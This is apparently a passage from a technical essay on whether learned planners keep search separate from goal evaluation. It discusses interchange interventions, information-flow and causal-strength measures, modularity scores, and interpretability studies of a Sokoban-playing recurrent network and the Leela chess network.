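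2. **Test the reading and writing directions separately.** This detects parasites and dormant pathways. Change each direction alone, and check whether the steering direction differs between goals when the maze stays the same. It is also worth training the same kind of map to produce an absurd effect, such as turning left whenever the goal changes from key to coin, wherever the coin is. If that works equally well, the original score is weak evidence for a goal variable.

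3. **Hold out whole goals, and vary the mazes.** This detects memorised answers and fixed pushes towards a move. If the map learned from keys and coins, test it on gems, provided the planner can already seek gems without intervention. The same change of goal should require a left turn in some mazes and a right turn in others. New mazes with the coin always on the right would not expose the parasite described above.

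4. **Intervene on the unmapped parts.** This detects spare copies of the goal, backup paths and other influences that the causal model omits. Keep the mapped search result and goal fixed, and check that the decision stays the same.

5. **Compare the intermediate variables as well as the final move.** This detects a planner that makes the predicted move for the wrong reason. After a goal swap, compare the later steps of its plan with those from a real run in the same maze with the new goal. If the first move agrees but the rest of the plan still leads to the old goal, the swap has changed the output without redirecting the search.

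## Measuring the information that search and evaluation share

Interchange tests check whether a network responds correctly when someone changes its search result or its goal. Researchers can also measure, in bits, how much information about the goal is in the part of the network that stores the search result. One bit is what a person learns from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If that part contains no information about the goal, that is some evidence that the network searches in the same way whatever the goal.

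The obvious way to count bits gives the wrong answer even for the two-colour planner, and the proposed fixes don't all give the same result.

### Sharing information without exchanging it

The mutual information of two variables is the average reduction in uncertainty about one of them that comes from learning the other. Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying Causal Influences*, define it as:

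I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))]

Each term compares how often two values occur together with how often they would if the variables were unrelated. Suppose the planner's routes and instructions are each blue half the time and vary independently. Each of the four combinations then has probability 0.25, which is 0.5 × 0.5, so every logarithm is 0 and s and g share 0 bits.

Now suppose the training levels usually ask for the colour that the route reaches, so that s = g in 90% of cases. The two matching combinations have probability 0.45 each and the other two have 0.05 each:

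I(s; g) = 0.9 × log₂(0.45/0.25) + 0.1 × log₂(0.05/0.25) = 0.763 − 0.232 = 0.53 bits

The planner's wiring is the same as before, so it still computes s from the route alone and g from the instruction alone. The 0.53 bits come entirely from the choice of training levels, because two parts of a network that receive related inputs will share information even if nothing passes between them.

The same mistake can give a variable credit for an output it doesn't affect. Ay (2020), in *Confounding Ghost Channels and Causality*, considers an output that copies one input and ignores another, when the two inputs tend to agree. The ignored input shares 0.53 bits with the output if the inputs agree 90% of the time, and the whole bit if they always agree. A planner that took every blue route regardless of its instruction would behave like this. At 90% agreement, its goal would seem to supply 0.53 bits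 of a decision it doesn't affect.

### Setting the cause by hand

Ay had already worked on a repair with Daniel Polani in 2008. Their measure, information flow, uses the probabilities that result when an experimenter sets the cause. Schamberg, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, write it as:

I(X → Y) = Σ p(x) Σ p(y | do(x)) log₂ [p(y | do(x)) / Σ p(x′) p(y | do(x′))]

The notation do(x) means an intervention that sets X to x. The outer sum runs over the values of X, the next over the values of Y, and the sum in the denominator over x′. Without the interventions, the formula would be ordinary mutual information.

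If we set g by hand in the two-colour planner, s is blue half the time whichever goal we choose, so the fraction inside the logarithm is 1 and the flow from g to s is 0 bits. The flow is the same whether the training levels match the two colours 50% or 90% of the time.

Lizier and Prokopenko (2010), in *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect*, show how much predictive value and causal influence can differ. They studied a cellular automaton, a row of cells in which each cell updates from its own state and those of its two neighbours. Knowing the left neighbour's state added 0.193 bits to a prediction that already used the cell's own past and its other neighbour. The information flow from the left neighbour, which measures its causal effect, was 0.523 bits. Much of the gap came from regions where the pattern repeats. In those regions, a cell's past is enough to predict its next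 state, so the neighbour adds almost nothing to the prediction, but changing the neighbour would still change the cell's next state. An observer could similarly underestimate the influence of one part of a recurrent planner on another when the planner repeats a familiar routine.

### A bit that neither variable supplies alone

Measuring information flow one cause at a time can also miss an influence. With uniform, independent inputs, the planner takes the route half the time whether we set its goal g to blue or to red. The flow from g to the output is therefore 0 bits, even though changing the goal reverses the decision on every route.

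We can solve this problem by holding s fixed as well. Conditional information flow, written I(X → Y | do(Z)), applies the formula at each fixed value of Z and averages the results. If we fix s, the route's colour, at blue, the planner takes the route when the goal is blue and does not take it when the goal is red, so g determines the output. Fixing s at red gives the same result with the colours reversed. The conditional flow from g to the output is therefore 1 bit.

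Synergy is information that several variables supply together but none of them supplies alone. Here s and g supply the whole bit together and nothing separately. A simple index subtracts the separate amounts from the joint one, which gives 1 − 0 − 0 = 1. The index turns negative when the variables carry the same information. For example, two neurons that both store g give 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 for information about the goal. A network with both synergy and repeated information can therefore score 0.

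A planner has to combine its search result with its goal somewhere, so synergy at the output is not evidence against separability. Synergy matters more if it appears earlier, in the part that is supposed to hold only the search result. A neuron that stores whether the two colours match gives no information about g by itself, but it determines g completely once the route is known.

Another way to deal with the dependence on context is to average each variable's contribution over the orders in which an observer might learn the variables, as *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (Janzing, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2021) does using Shapley values. The goal g contributes 0 bits if the observer learns it first and 1 bit if the observer already knows s, so its share is 0.5 bits, and s gets the other 0.5. The shares add up to the total of 1 bit, but they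 would be the same if s and g each supplied half a bit independently, so for a planner it is better to report the 0 and the 1 separately.

### Cutting a connection

*Quantifying Causal Influences* takes a different approach. It treats an arrow in a causal model as a wire and measures the effect of cutting it. Something still has to enter the loose end, so Janzing and colleagues feed it random values of the cause, drawn with their usual frequencies. For an arrow from X to Y, where Z stands for Y's other causes, the causal strength is:

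C(X → Y) = Σ p(x, y, z) log₂ [p(y | x, z) / Σ p(x′) p(y | x′, z)]

The ratio compares the working system (numerator) with the system after the cut (denominator). Researchers can make the cut by shuffling the values of X among the recorded runs. This is very close to an interchange intervention whose source is a randomly chosen run, so those who run goal swaps already have most of the data they need.

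In the two-colour planner, s and g determine the decision, so the numerator is 1. After we cut the wire from g, the planner takes half of all routes whatever their colour, so the denominator is 1/2. The strength is log₂ 2 = 1 bit, however often the training levels match the two colours.

Janzing and colleagues judge the alternatives against five requirements. If an arrow has zero strength, for instance, deleting it must leave a causal graph that is still compatible with the data. The strength must also depend only on how the effect responds to its causes and on how those causes vary together. The simpler measures fail in different ways:

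- **The average causal effect** is the change in the output's average when the cause changes. It is 0 for g in the planner, because the effects on blue and red routes cancel.
- **Mutual information** can be positive when the arrow doesn't exist, as it is for s and g.
- **Conditional mutual information** measures what g adds for an observer who already knows s. It is 0.47 bits when the colours match 90% of the time, and 0 when they always match, even though the planner still compares them. In this planner the shortfall from 1 bit is exactly the information that s and g share.
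- **Transfer entropy** measures how much one time series helps to predict another, beyond what the second series' own past reveals. If two variables copy each other at every step with a 1% error rate, it gives 0.06 bits, whereas the causal strength is 0.92 bits. As the copying becomes perfect, transfer entropy falls to 0 and causal strength rises to 1.

They also reject information flow. The unconditional version is 0 for the goal, and the conditional version can depend on why the causes are correlated. Suppose a level designer looks at the route and then writes an instruction that matches it 90% of the time. Setting the route's colour then changes which instructions are likely, and the conditional flow from g to the output is 0.47 bits. If the designer writes the instruction first and builds a route to suit it, the flow is 1 bit, even though each level appears just as often as before. This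 objection is less serious for a network, because an experimenter can set s internally after the network has received both inputs. The edit can't change the instruction, so the flow is 1 bit in both cases.

Causal strength can also mislead, because repetition can hide an influence. Suppose a planner stores three copies of its goal and uses the majority value. Cutting the wire from any one copy has no effect, so each wire has zero strength. Cutting two wires gives a strength of 0.42 bits, because the two random values outvote the remaining copy a quarter of the time, and cutting all three gives 1 bit. A researcher who tested the wires one at a time would wrongly conclude that the goal doesn't affect the planner.

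Schamberg and colleagues add that both measures depend on how often each value of the cause occurs. In their example, winning the lottery greatly changes a person's spending, but the lottery's measured effect is close to zero bits because almost nobody wins. Likewise, if an instruction asks for red in only 1% of levels, the flow from g to the output with s held fixed is 0.08 bits, even though changing the goal still reverses every decision.

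Janzing and colleagues mention an alternative, channel capacity, which is the largest mutual information that any choice of input frequencies could produce. For the planner, it is 1 bit with s held fixed. They prefer mutual information for the simple case of one cause and one effect, because the effects of rare inputs are hard to estimate from sparse data. Capacity seems better for retargeting, because the engineer wants to know what would happen under a goal the network seldom pursues, and can run the network on that goal as often as necessary.

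### The example networks in bits

The table below shows how much information about the goal is in different parts of the example networks. Network 1 stores s + g and s − g, and network 2 stores its search result in slot a when red is wanted and in slot c when blue is wanted. The last row is for the planner that stores g on one neuron and the match on another.

The first column gives the ordinary mutual information when s = g in 90% of cases. The second gives the information flow from the instruction, and the third gives the same flow with the route held fixed. Intervening on the instruction breaks its link with the route, so neither flow depends on how often s = g.

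| Part | Observed, colours match in 90% | Flow from the instruction | Flow with the route fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1, first neuron | 0.90 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Network 1, second neuron | 0.10 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Network 1, recovered s direction | 0.53 | 0 | 0 |
| Network 2, the pair (a, c) | 0.77 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Network 2, the sum a + c | 0.53 | 0 | 0 |
| Match neuron | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The figure for network 1's first neuron is 0.5 because its value is 2 or −2 half the time, which reveals the goal, and 0 the other half, which reveals nothing. In network 2, the pair (a, c) reveals the goal only on blue routes, where one of the slots holds a 1. On red routes, both slots hold 0 whatever the goal.

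Observation ranks these parts badly. It gives 0.10 bits to network 1's second neuron, which mixes search and goal, and 0.53 bits to the recovered s direction, so the neuron appears to be the purer record of the search. It also gives the match neuron 0 bits, a perfect score. Only the last column identifies every part whose value depends on the goal.

Changing the basis changes the figures for individual coordinates. Rotating network 1 by 45 degrees replaces two neurons that carry 0.5 bits each with one direction that carries 0 bits and another that carries 1. The layer as a whole carries 1 bit about g in any basis, because an invertible map preserves information. The 0.53 bits that s and g share in the training levels and the flow from the instruction to the output also stay the same, since neither involves the layer's coordinates.

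The row for a + c shows a more serious limit. This sum always equals s, so by these figures network 2 looks as cleanly separated as network 1. But the rest of the network can't use the information in this form, because the output reads either a or c, never their sum. For example, a blue route gives a = 1 and c = 0 when red is wanted. If we copy in the sum from a red route and keep the difference between the slots, a becomes 0.5 and c becomes −0.5, and the output is 0.5, halfway between taking the route and refusing it.

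The measured flow also depends on where the experimenter intervenes. Changing the instruction changes the contents of a and c. Changing the third neuron, which stores g in the same layer, does not change them, so the flow from that neuron to the pair is 0 bits. This is why network 2 fails the goal swap, although an engineer who saw only the 0 might expect a clean edit.

### From shared information to modularity scores

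The measures so far require the researcher to specify which part of the network does the search. A modularity score is meant to find the parts automatically, by dividing the network into groups whose members interact more with each other than with members of other groups.

In 2022 a group of alignment researchers proposed basing such a score on interventional mutual information. They pointed out that conditioning on the input doesn't work in a network, because the input determines everything else. Suppose one part divides an input number by three and passes the result to another part, which also receives the original number. The result contains no new information for an observer who knows the input, but the second part still relies on the first to do the division. Similarly, an evaluation relies on a search even though the maze already determines the search's answer.

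Their remedy was to give the sending part values it normally takes on other inputs and record how the receiving part responds. They would repeat this for many ways of splitting the network in two. The split with the least exchange of information defines the modules, and the score is the average exchange over all splits divided by that minimum. They had tried the underlying measure only on a thought experiment with coin tosses. Testing every split is impractical, since even 20 neurons can be split in 524,287 ways, so they suggested sampling. If the two parts were completely isolated, which is the ideal case, the minimum would be 0 and the score would be undefined.

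They also doubted that neurons were the right units for defining modules, because single neurons often respond to several unrelated features, and they considered using subspaces instead. Network 1 supports this doubt, because the only way to split it by neurons leaves a mixture of s and g on each side.

The proposal was a reaction against scores from graph theory that treat a network's weights as the strengths of its connections. A large weight into a neuron that never activates changes such a score without affecting what the network does. At least one of these methods also discards the biases, the constants that help determine whether a neuron activates.

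*Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks* (Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) uses a score simple enough to optimise during training. The score is the sum of the squared weights inside clusters divided by the sum of all the squared weights. It was 0.6 for an ordinary image classifier split into two clusters, where a random split would give 0.5.

This score also depends on the basis. If the layer before network 1 stores s and g on separate neurons, the weights into network 1 are 1, 1, 1 and −1. Half of the squared total lies inside the clusters however we pair the neurons, so the score is 0.5, no better than chance. In the basis of s and g, the score is 1.

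Golechha and colleagues then trained networks to raise the score. A small transformer learned modular addition perfectly with every component fully clustered, so a network can perform well with strictly separated weights, at least on a simple task. The clustered image classifiers also had smaller circuits (the subnetworks responsible for particular behaviours), which should make them easier to analyse. But the clusters didn't specialise more than those of ordinary networks. In the image classifiers, some clusters could on their own recognise a class such as trucks, with or without the special training. In a language model trained on chemistry problems, clusters hardly specialised by topic in either case. Pushing a planner's weights into two blocks would therefore give no assurance that one block searches and the other evaluates.

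Scores based on activity are also ambiguous, because a neuron's function can mean either what it responds to or what it affects. In *Clustering units in neural networks*, Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022) call these upstream and downstream similarity. They trained 270 small networks to recognise handwritten digits, kept the 249 that reached 80% accuracy, and grouped the neurons in each hidden layer using eight measures of similarity. The upstream measures compared how neurons respond to inputs, and the downstream measures compared how changes in neurons affect the output or the training loss.

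The grouping method maximises a standard score called Q, which is the share of total similarity that falls inside groups minus the share expected by chance. For two equal groups with no similarity between them, Q is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

The upstream measures mostly agreed with one another about which neurons belonged together, and so did the downstream measures, but the two families agreed little with each other. Training reduced this mismatch only slightly. In a planner, then, neurons that respond to the maze in similar ways may not be the ones that the decision uses together, which was also the problem with a + c.

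A high Q may not mean much either. Lange and colleagues expected dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, to lower Q by spreading each function over many neurons. Instead, dropout raised Q more than any other method they tried, because the neurons within a group became near-copies of each other. They also acknowledge that comparing neurons in pairs can miss dependence among larger groups. In the two-colour planner, for example, s, g and the match are pairwise independent when the inputs are uniform, but any two of them determine the third.

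An upstream method can easily draw the wrong boundary in Network 2. With uniform inputs, the covariance between the two search slots has magnitude 1/16, while the covariance between either slot and the goal neuron is 1/8. The method is therefore more likely to group a slot with the goal neuron than with the other slot.

### Valid and broken explanations

The benchmark by Méloux and colleagues tested whether measures of this general kind can distinguish correct explanations from broken ones. Its information-based measures included linear probes and representational similarity, which compares how two systems arrange the same inputs. They also included the information bottleneck, which favors compact descriptions that preserve what is relevant to the output, and a causal version that measures relevance under interventions.

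Both bottleneck scores often assigned a high error to correct explanations, because they respond to details of the input distribution unrelated to causal agreement. None of the information-based measures reliably detected the faults in the six purpose-built cases. Méloux and colleagues attribute this to the measures capturing which information is present but not how the system transforms it.

Mutual information can't show whether a variable has the right value, because it doesn't change when we relabel the variable's values one for one. In the case with the wrong intermediate value, 3x instead of 2x, both values share the same number of bits with x and with the output, so no amount of data would reveal the error. The same property keeps a layer's total the same in every basis.

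The causal bottleneck's failure suggests that adding interventions to an information score isn't enough. But the benchmark's information-based group didn't include information flow or causal strength, so its results don't directly apply to them. Those measures were also designed for the narrower task of estimating how strongly one variable affects another in a causal model the researcher has already chosen.

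### Estimating bits in a real layer

For the small examples, we can list every case. Measuring shared information is very hard in a hidden layer, which has hundreds of activations that can take almost any value.

The usual shortcut is to sort each neuron's activation into buckets and count the runs in each combination of buckets. Ten neurons with ten buckets each give 10 billion combinations, so 1,000 test runs will probably all land in different ones. Each occupied combination then contains only one run, and the estimate is the full 1 bit even if the neurons are unrelated to the goal. Shuffling the goal labels and repeating the calculation reveals this error, since the true answer for shuffled labels is 0.

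Finer measurement doesn't solve the problem, because when one continuous variable exactly determines another, their mutual information is infinite, and a network without added noise is full of such relations. When Janzing and colleagues tested an estimator on simulated linear systems with known answers, it was noticeably biased for some connections, and its errors became large as the noise approached zero. Lange and colleagues abandoned a plan to compare whole groups of neurons because the available measures were too sensitive to group size.

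Even a perfect estimate of the shared information could mislead, because it measures what an ideal observer could work out, and later layers may be much less sensitive. Suppose the search part stores s + 0.001g. An observer who measured this value exactly could recover the goal completely, so it carries 1 bit about g, although the 0.001g term is probably far too small to affect the decision.

A linear probe is a more practical tool. Subtracting its average prediction loss on new data from the uncertainty about the goal, both in bits, gives a lower bound on the mutual information between the activations and the goal. If two goals are equally common, the uncertainty is 1 bit, so a loss of 0.2 bits means the activations carry at least 0.8 bits about the goal. To show that the goal influences the activations, the researcher has to assign goals to mazes at random. If the probe fails, the activations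 may still carry the information in a form it can't read.

The calculation is much easier when the effect is a decision. Suppose a planner has two equally weighted goals and no randomness. In a given maze, the flow from the goal to the first move is 1 bit if the two goals produce different moves and 0 if they produce the same one, so running the planner once with each goal gives the exact value. The average over mazes is the fraction of mazes in which the goal changes the first move.

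Information measures are therefore most useful for deciding where to run swaps. By holding the maze fixed and changing only the instruction, a researcher can use probes to find the layers where the search part begins to contain information about the goal. Editing the goal alone is most likely to leave an outdated search result behind in those layers. Another layer with a low reading is a good candidate for the edit, but only a swap can show whether the rest of the planner will use the new combination correctly.

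## What experiments on Sokoban and chess networks show

The best-understood learned planner is a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. Researchers have read the network's plans from its activations, rewritten them, and traced much of the planning procedure to particular weights. They have also found look-ahead in a far stronger network that plays chess. None of these experiments was designed to measure separability, so we have to compare their results with the factored, fused and goal-specific models.

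### The game and the network

In Sokoban, the player moves up, down, left or right on a grid with walls. Walking into a box pushes it one square, but the player cannot pull boxes. The standard levels have four boxes and four targets in an 8 × 8 playable area, and the player wins by getting every box onto a target. A single push of a box into a corner can make the level impossible to solve.

The network is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a design that Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. It learned by model-free reinforcement learning (trial and error for reward), without a built-in search or a model of the game's rules. In the version that Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained for *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, the rewards are −0.1 for each step, +1 for putting a box on a target, −1 for taking it off, and +10 for finishing the level.

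Each of the DRC's three layers has 32 channels, and each channel is a grid that matches the board, with one number per square. The layers update these grids with kernels, small sets of weights that compute a square's new value from the 3 × 3 patch around it. The same kernels apply everywhere on the board, and each update passes information mostly to neighbouring squares. All three layers run three times before every move, and each round is called a tick. The grids persist between moves, so the network can continue computing a plan as it plays. Two output heads use the final grids. The policy head chooses the move, and the value head predicts the reward still to come.

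The agent performs better with more computation. Forcing it to stand still for the first six steps of a level raises its success rate by 4.7%. The agent also sometimes walks in a circle early in a level without touching a box, which lowers its reward. The forced pause eliminates about 75% of these early circles, so the agent probably makes them to give the network time to compute.

### Reading and rewriting the plan

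In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) required a planning agent to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on them. To look for plans, they trained linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction (if any) from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction (if any) in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each probe received only the 32 activations at one square of one layer, but it did much better than a probe that received the raw board. The predicted directions usually joined up into routes from boxes to targets.

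When the researchers held the agent still for five steps, giving it 15 extra ticks of computation, the decoded plans predicted its later actions better. In some levels, the network first planned a shorter route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one that worked. This is their main evidence for evaluation. It shows that the network replaces bad plans with better ones, but it doesn't show which part of the network scores them.

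For the third condition, they built levels with a short route and a long one. The agent normally takes the short route. They added the probe's "never" vector to the activations at squares on that route. At the start of the long route, they added the vector for the appropriate direction. An edit counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. They used 200 levels in which the agent had two routes and 200 in which a box did. As a baseline, they added random vectors of similar size.

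| Layer edited | Agent's route | Random vectors | Box's route | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random baselines were surprisingly high and varied greatly between sets of vectors, with a standard deviation of more than 30 points for the agent's route. Apparently, disturbing the short route arbitrarily is sometimes enough to make the agent take another route. The clearest result for boxes is therefore in layer 3, where random vectors almost never worked.

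These edits change the agent's plan but not its goal, which is still to put every box on one of the same targets. That makes them closer to a search swap than to a goal swap. They support half of the separability claim, because the rest of the network still solved the level after the researchers changed part of the plan. But a search swap would copy a plan from a run on another level, whereas these vectors came from a probe. It is also unclear what "never" does inside the network. It could act as an imaginary wall that the search has to go around, or it could lower the score of those squares, and either would make the agent take the longer route.

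Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) ran a harder test, using difficult standard levels and changing one step of the plan at a time. Editing a box's direction had the intended effect in 49.3% of cases. Because many single changes would have ruined the level, they also tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked, which raised the figure to 82.5%.

Another probe was trained to predict which target would receive the next box. Editing that prediction is the nearest thing to a goal edit in these Sokoban experiments, and it worked in only 4.6% of cases on average and 13.2% at best. This isn't strong evidence against separability. The network may derive the next target from the route, in which case changing the target would have no effect. The edit also changed the activations at only one square, while those at the other squares still encoded the old plan.

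The network tends to undo such edits. When the researchers stopped intervening, it usually computed a better plan and followed it. This is unsurprising, because every layer receives the board again at every tick. A goal swap in the DRC would have to be repeated throughout the run, or the network would pick up the original targets from the board again.

### How the plan grows

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that individual channels store the network's plan, so it can be read without probes. In a "right" channel, for example, a high value at a square means that a box there will go right. They inspected all 96 channels and labelled 59 as path channels: 20 for box movements, 10 for the agent's movements and 29 that combine several directions. Of the other 37, eight mainly mark the targets, eight carry the next action, and 21 have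 no clear meaning.

Single channels are the most restrictive kind of map, so a lookup table is much less of a worry here. The researchers only had to shift each channel by up to two squares, because the grids don't line up exactly with the board. Editing the box channels changed the agent's action as intended in 86.3% of cases, compared with 82.5% for the earlier probe. For the agent's own movement, the figures were 53.2% and 20.7%. The researchers attribute the difference to the probes also giving weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. The 2024 paper had also tried sparse autoencoders, whose features predicted actions slightly less well than single channels did.

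The channels that carry the next action scored highest, at 98.9% and 99.7%. These channels sit just before the output, so their scores provide almost no evidence about search.

To test their labels, the researchers erased the information a group of channels carried over from the previous step and let the network recompute those channels from the current board and everything else. Erasing all 59 path channels lowered the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the 37 other channels. To compare groups of equal size, they also erased random sets of 37 path channels, which lowered the solve rate by 41.3%. The plan's long-term memory is therefore mostly in the path channels.

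The 37 other channels include the ones that mark targets, but this ablation does not show that the goal matters little. It measures what information the network has to carry from one step to the next. Target locations don't have to be carried over, because the targets are still visible on the board and the network can restore that information within the same step.

The planning procedure has four parts:

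1. **Starting.** Kernels that respond to boxes, targets and the agent switch on a few path-channel squares next to them.
2. **Extending.** Other kernels lengthen these segments square by square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. The kernels for going straight are stronger than those for turning, so a segment turns mainly when it can't continue.
3. **Pruning.** Walls produce negative values in the path channels. The extension kernels carry these values back along a segment that has hit a wall, which weakens it and lets an alternative grow.
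4. **Choosing.** Where segments pull a box in different directions, the channels suppress each other until the strongest direction remains. This is a winner-takes-all mechanism.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested the last two parts by intervening on the network. In one large level, they forced the negative values at a wall to be positive, and the network planned a route through the wall. They repeated the edit on transitions, taken from 512 levels, in which a segment had suddenly weakened next to a negative square. The edit prevented the weakening in 85.1% of cases in channels for distant moves and 48.9% in channels for imminent ones, where negative values also have other uses. In another level with two equally good routes, cutting the connections between the "down" and "right" channels left both routes active.

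This second result revises the team's 2024 conclusion, reported with low confidence, that the DRC does not search by comparing several plans. They had concluded this because they could find neither simultaneous plans nor a mechanism for choosing between them, but they later found both. They also found path channels, extension kernels and signs of the winner-takes-all mechanism in four more networks trained from different random starting points, although the suppression pattern was less clear in some.

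### Where the scores are

The DRC's value head predicts future reward, but the policy head does not use this prediction to choose moves. Any evaluation that guides the moves must therefore happen elsewhere in the network. Replacing the trained network's value head would not change its moves, whereas replacing Stockfish's scorer could.

The 2024 paper also suggests that the value head's prediction comes from the plan. A probe on a whole layer explained 97.7% to 99.7% of the variation in the predicted value. A probe on single squares explained 41.0% to 79.2%, and there was no sign that it detected separate values for separate plans. Each step reduces the reward by 0.1, so the length of the remaining route nearly determines the remaining reward, which could be estimated by counting the squares on the planned route.

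The evaluation that selects the plan appears to be in the path channels. Taufeeque and colleagues compare these channels' activations to a Q function, which gives the value of taking a given action in a given state. Targets supply positive values and walls supply negative ones, the kernels spread both along the routes, and the network selects the strongest route. A single activation therefore records both that a route goes right from a square and how strongly the network favours going that way.

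These activations are no lower for long routes than for short ones, as a proper value would be, given that the training reward penalises every step. The network still usually selects short routes because they are completed first. If a segment grows by one square per round from each end, a 7-square route joins up after four rounds and a 13-square route after seven. (The real network can extend a plan by several squares per step, because it has several channels for each direction.) By the time the long route is complete, the short one has already begun to suppress it.

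The researchers tested this explanation by removing the shorter route's head start. They built a level with a 13-square route and a 7-square route, and wrote both into the network's starting state with two squares missing from each. Both routes reached the target, and the network chose the long one because it arrived with a higher activation. When they left three squares missing from the long route and two from the short one, the network chose the short one. This is one handmade level with an artificial starting state, but the explanation predicts the reversal, and a stored penalty for length would not easily produce it.

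An engineer trying to retarget the agent so that it no longer favors short routes could search the activations for a "shortness" variable and find nothing to edit, because the preference is a side effect of how quickly the search spreads.

Conversely, changing the search also seems to affect which plans are selected. The trained network fails on large levels because its activations fade as a route gets longer. Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights that maintain and update the plan by 1.2, and the network then solved zigzag levels up to 25 × 25, where it had previously stopped at 15 × 15. With a factor of 1.4 on a 40 × 40 level, the plan got stuck in a loop and could no longer backtrack. (The main text reports that the same factor worked on a level of that size, so the safe range is unclear.) The modest change extended the search and left the goal intact, which supports separability.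 The bigger one damaged pruning, because the kernels that extend good routes also carry the signal that a route is blocked.

### Which causal model fits

Before comparing the three models, we have to decide what the goal variable g is in Sokoban. It could be the rule that boxes belong on targets, but that rule never changes, so swaps between ordinary levels can't test it, just as they can't test the corridor planner's fixed goal. It could also be the location of the targets, which a researcher can vary while keeping the walls and boxes the same. In that case, s is a record of where the available routes lead.

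The factored model fits the DRC poorly at the level of channels. That model requires a record of the routes that would still be usable if the targets moved. The DRC stores the targets in their own channels, but half of its plan grows backwards from the targets, so the contents of the path channels depend on where the targets are. The first few squares of a segment that grows forwards from a box are a partial exception, since they probably depend only on the box and the walls around it.

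The fused model describes activation strength well, since nobody has found a route's score stored apart from the route. But a fused planner would store only its final conclusion, whereas the DRC stores the whole route, with a direction for every square, and a researcher can edit one part of it.

Of the three models, the goal-specific one is the closest fit at this level of detail, because moving a target changes the search from its first tick. Its name is a little misleading, though, because the same kernels extend segments from any target on the board. The network therefore has one procedure with different starting points rather than a separate procedure for each goal.

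Search looks more separable from evaluation when the algorithm is considered as a whole. Given a board and a set of target squares, the network returns a route, and it does so for targets throughout the grid. Bush and colleagues also show it planning in levels with extra boxes and targets. Described this way, the search accepts a range of goals, much like Wentworth's general-purpose search, though the goals can only be places to put boxes. Replacing the targets before planning starts should work well. Replacing them halfway through would leave route segments built from the old targets, and the network would need time to remove them.

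How separable search is from evaluation therefore depends on the level of detail and on which part of the goal an engineer wants to change. The last column of this table is an inference from the mechanism, since the experiments didn't try most of these edits.

| Part of the goal | How it enters the network | What an edit would probably require |
|---|---|---|
| Where the targets are | Starting points for backward segments | New targets at every tick, and time to search again |
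| Boxes belong on targets | Kernels that start segments at target squares | Changing those kernels |
| Blocked routes are bad | Negative values that travel along the plan | Changing the signals at the walls |
| Short routes are better | The speed at which segments spread | Changing the search itself |

Some of the network's choices don't appear in any of these rows. Taufeeque and colleagues can't explain how it decides when to leave one box and work on another, or why moving the agent by one square sometimes changes the plan. Any current causal model of the DRC has to leave these choices out.

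### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is a very strong chess engine that combines a neural network with a conventional search program. The experiments study the network without the search program. In a single forward pass, the network takes a position and outputs a probability for every legal move. It has 15 layers and a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares. As in the DRC, a policy head and a value head share the same body of layers.

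Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, tested whether the network looks ahead to its own later moves. They selected about 22,500 puzzles that it solves and a weaker network doesn't. In each puzzle, the player makes the first and third moves, and the opponent makes the second. For each puzzle, they altered the board slightly to change the best move, then copied one square's activations from a run on the altered board into a run on the original.

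Replacing the tenth-layer activations on the square where the third move lands lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The most influential of the ordinary squares had an average effect of only 0.55. A probe identified the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% in an untrained network.

Attention heads copy information between squares, and one head in the twelfth layer often copies this information from the third move's square to the first move's, where the network uses it. Deleting that link lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, a much larger effect than deleting the head's 4,095 other links together.

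Jenner and colleagues copied activations between boards, which covers the first three steps of an interchange intervention. They did not complete the fourth because they had no causal model to predict which move should replace the correct one. They measured only how much the copying reduced the network's preference for the correct move. They also followed only one line of play in each puzzle and say they did not test whether the network compares several lines.

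Cruz (2025) took up that question in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, using puzzles with two plausible lines, where the network gave each first move a probability of at least 30%. After further filtering, about 600 of four million puzzles remained. Disturbing the first-move square of one line made the network more likely to choose the other line. Disturbing the third-move square often had the same effect, so a later move in a line the network might reject can influence its choice of first move. The attention head found earlier seemed to carry information along each line separately.

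This is the best evidence that the chess network compares lines, but it is limited. The groups of puzzles in the main comparison contained between 36 and 111 examples, and Cruz says he can't rule out sophisticated pattern matching. The evidence also doesn't show what the third-move square stores. Disturbing that square would affect the first move in the same way whether it erased the line, which would change the search, or made the line look worse, which would change the evaluation.

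Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, studied a newer Leela network. They replaced its layers with approximations built from many simpler features, and found that the features supporting different candidate moves form largely parallel pathways. They also found features that respond to how good the position is, including one that is active across the chessboard when the network rates the position very highly. These features rate the position as a whole, but comparing lines of play would require a score for each line.

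In their main example, White can checkmate at once with the queen, but the network gives that move a probability of only 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for a pawn capture. The pathway for the checkmate combines attacking information from a bishop with defensive information about an enemy rook. Lin and colleagues attribute the checkmate's low probability to excessive weight on a defensive consideration involving a pawn. If they are right, the network takes considerations for and against a move into account while it is still computing the move's consequences.

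### When look-ahead and choice disagree

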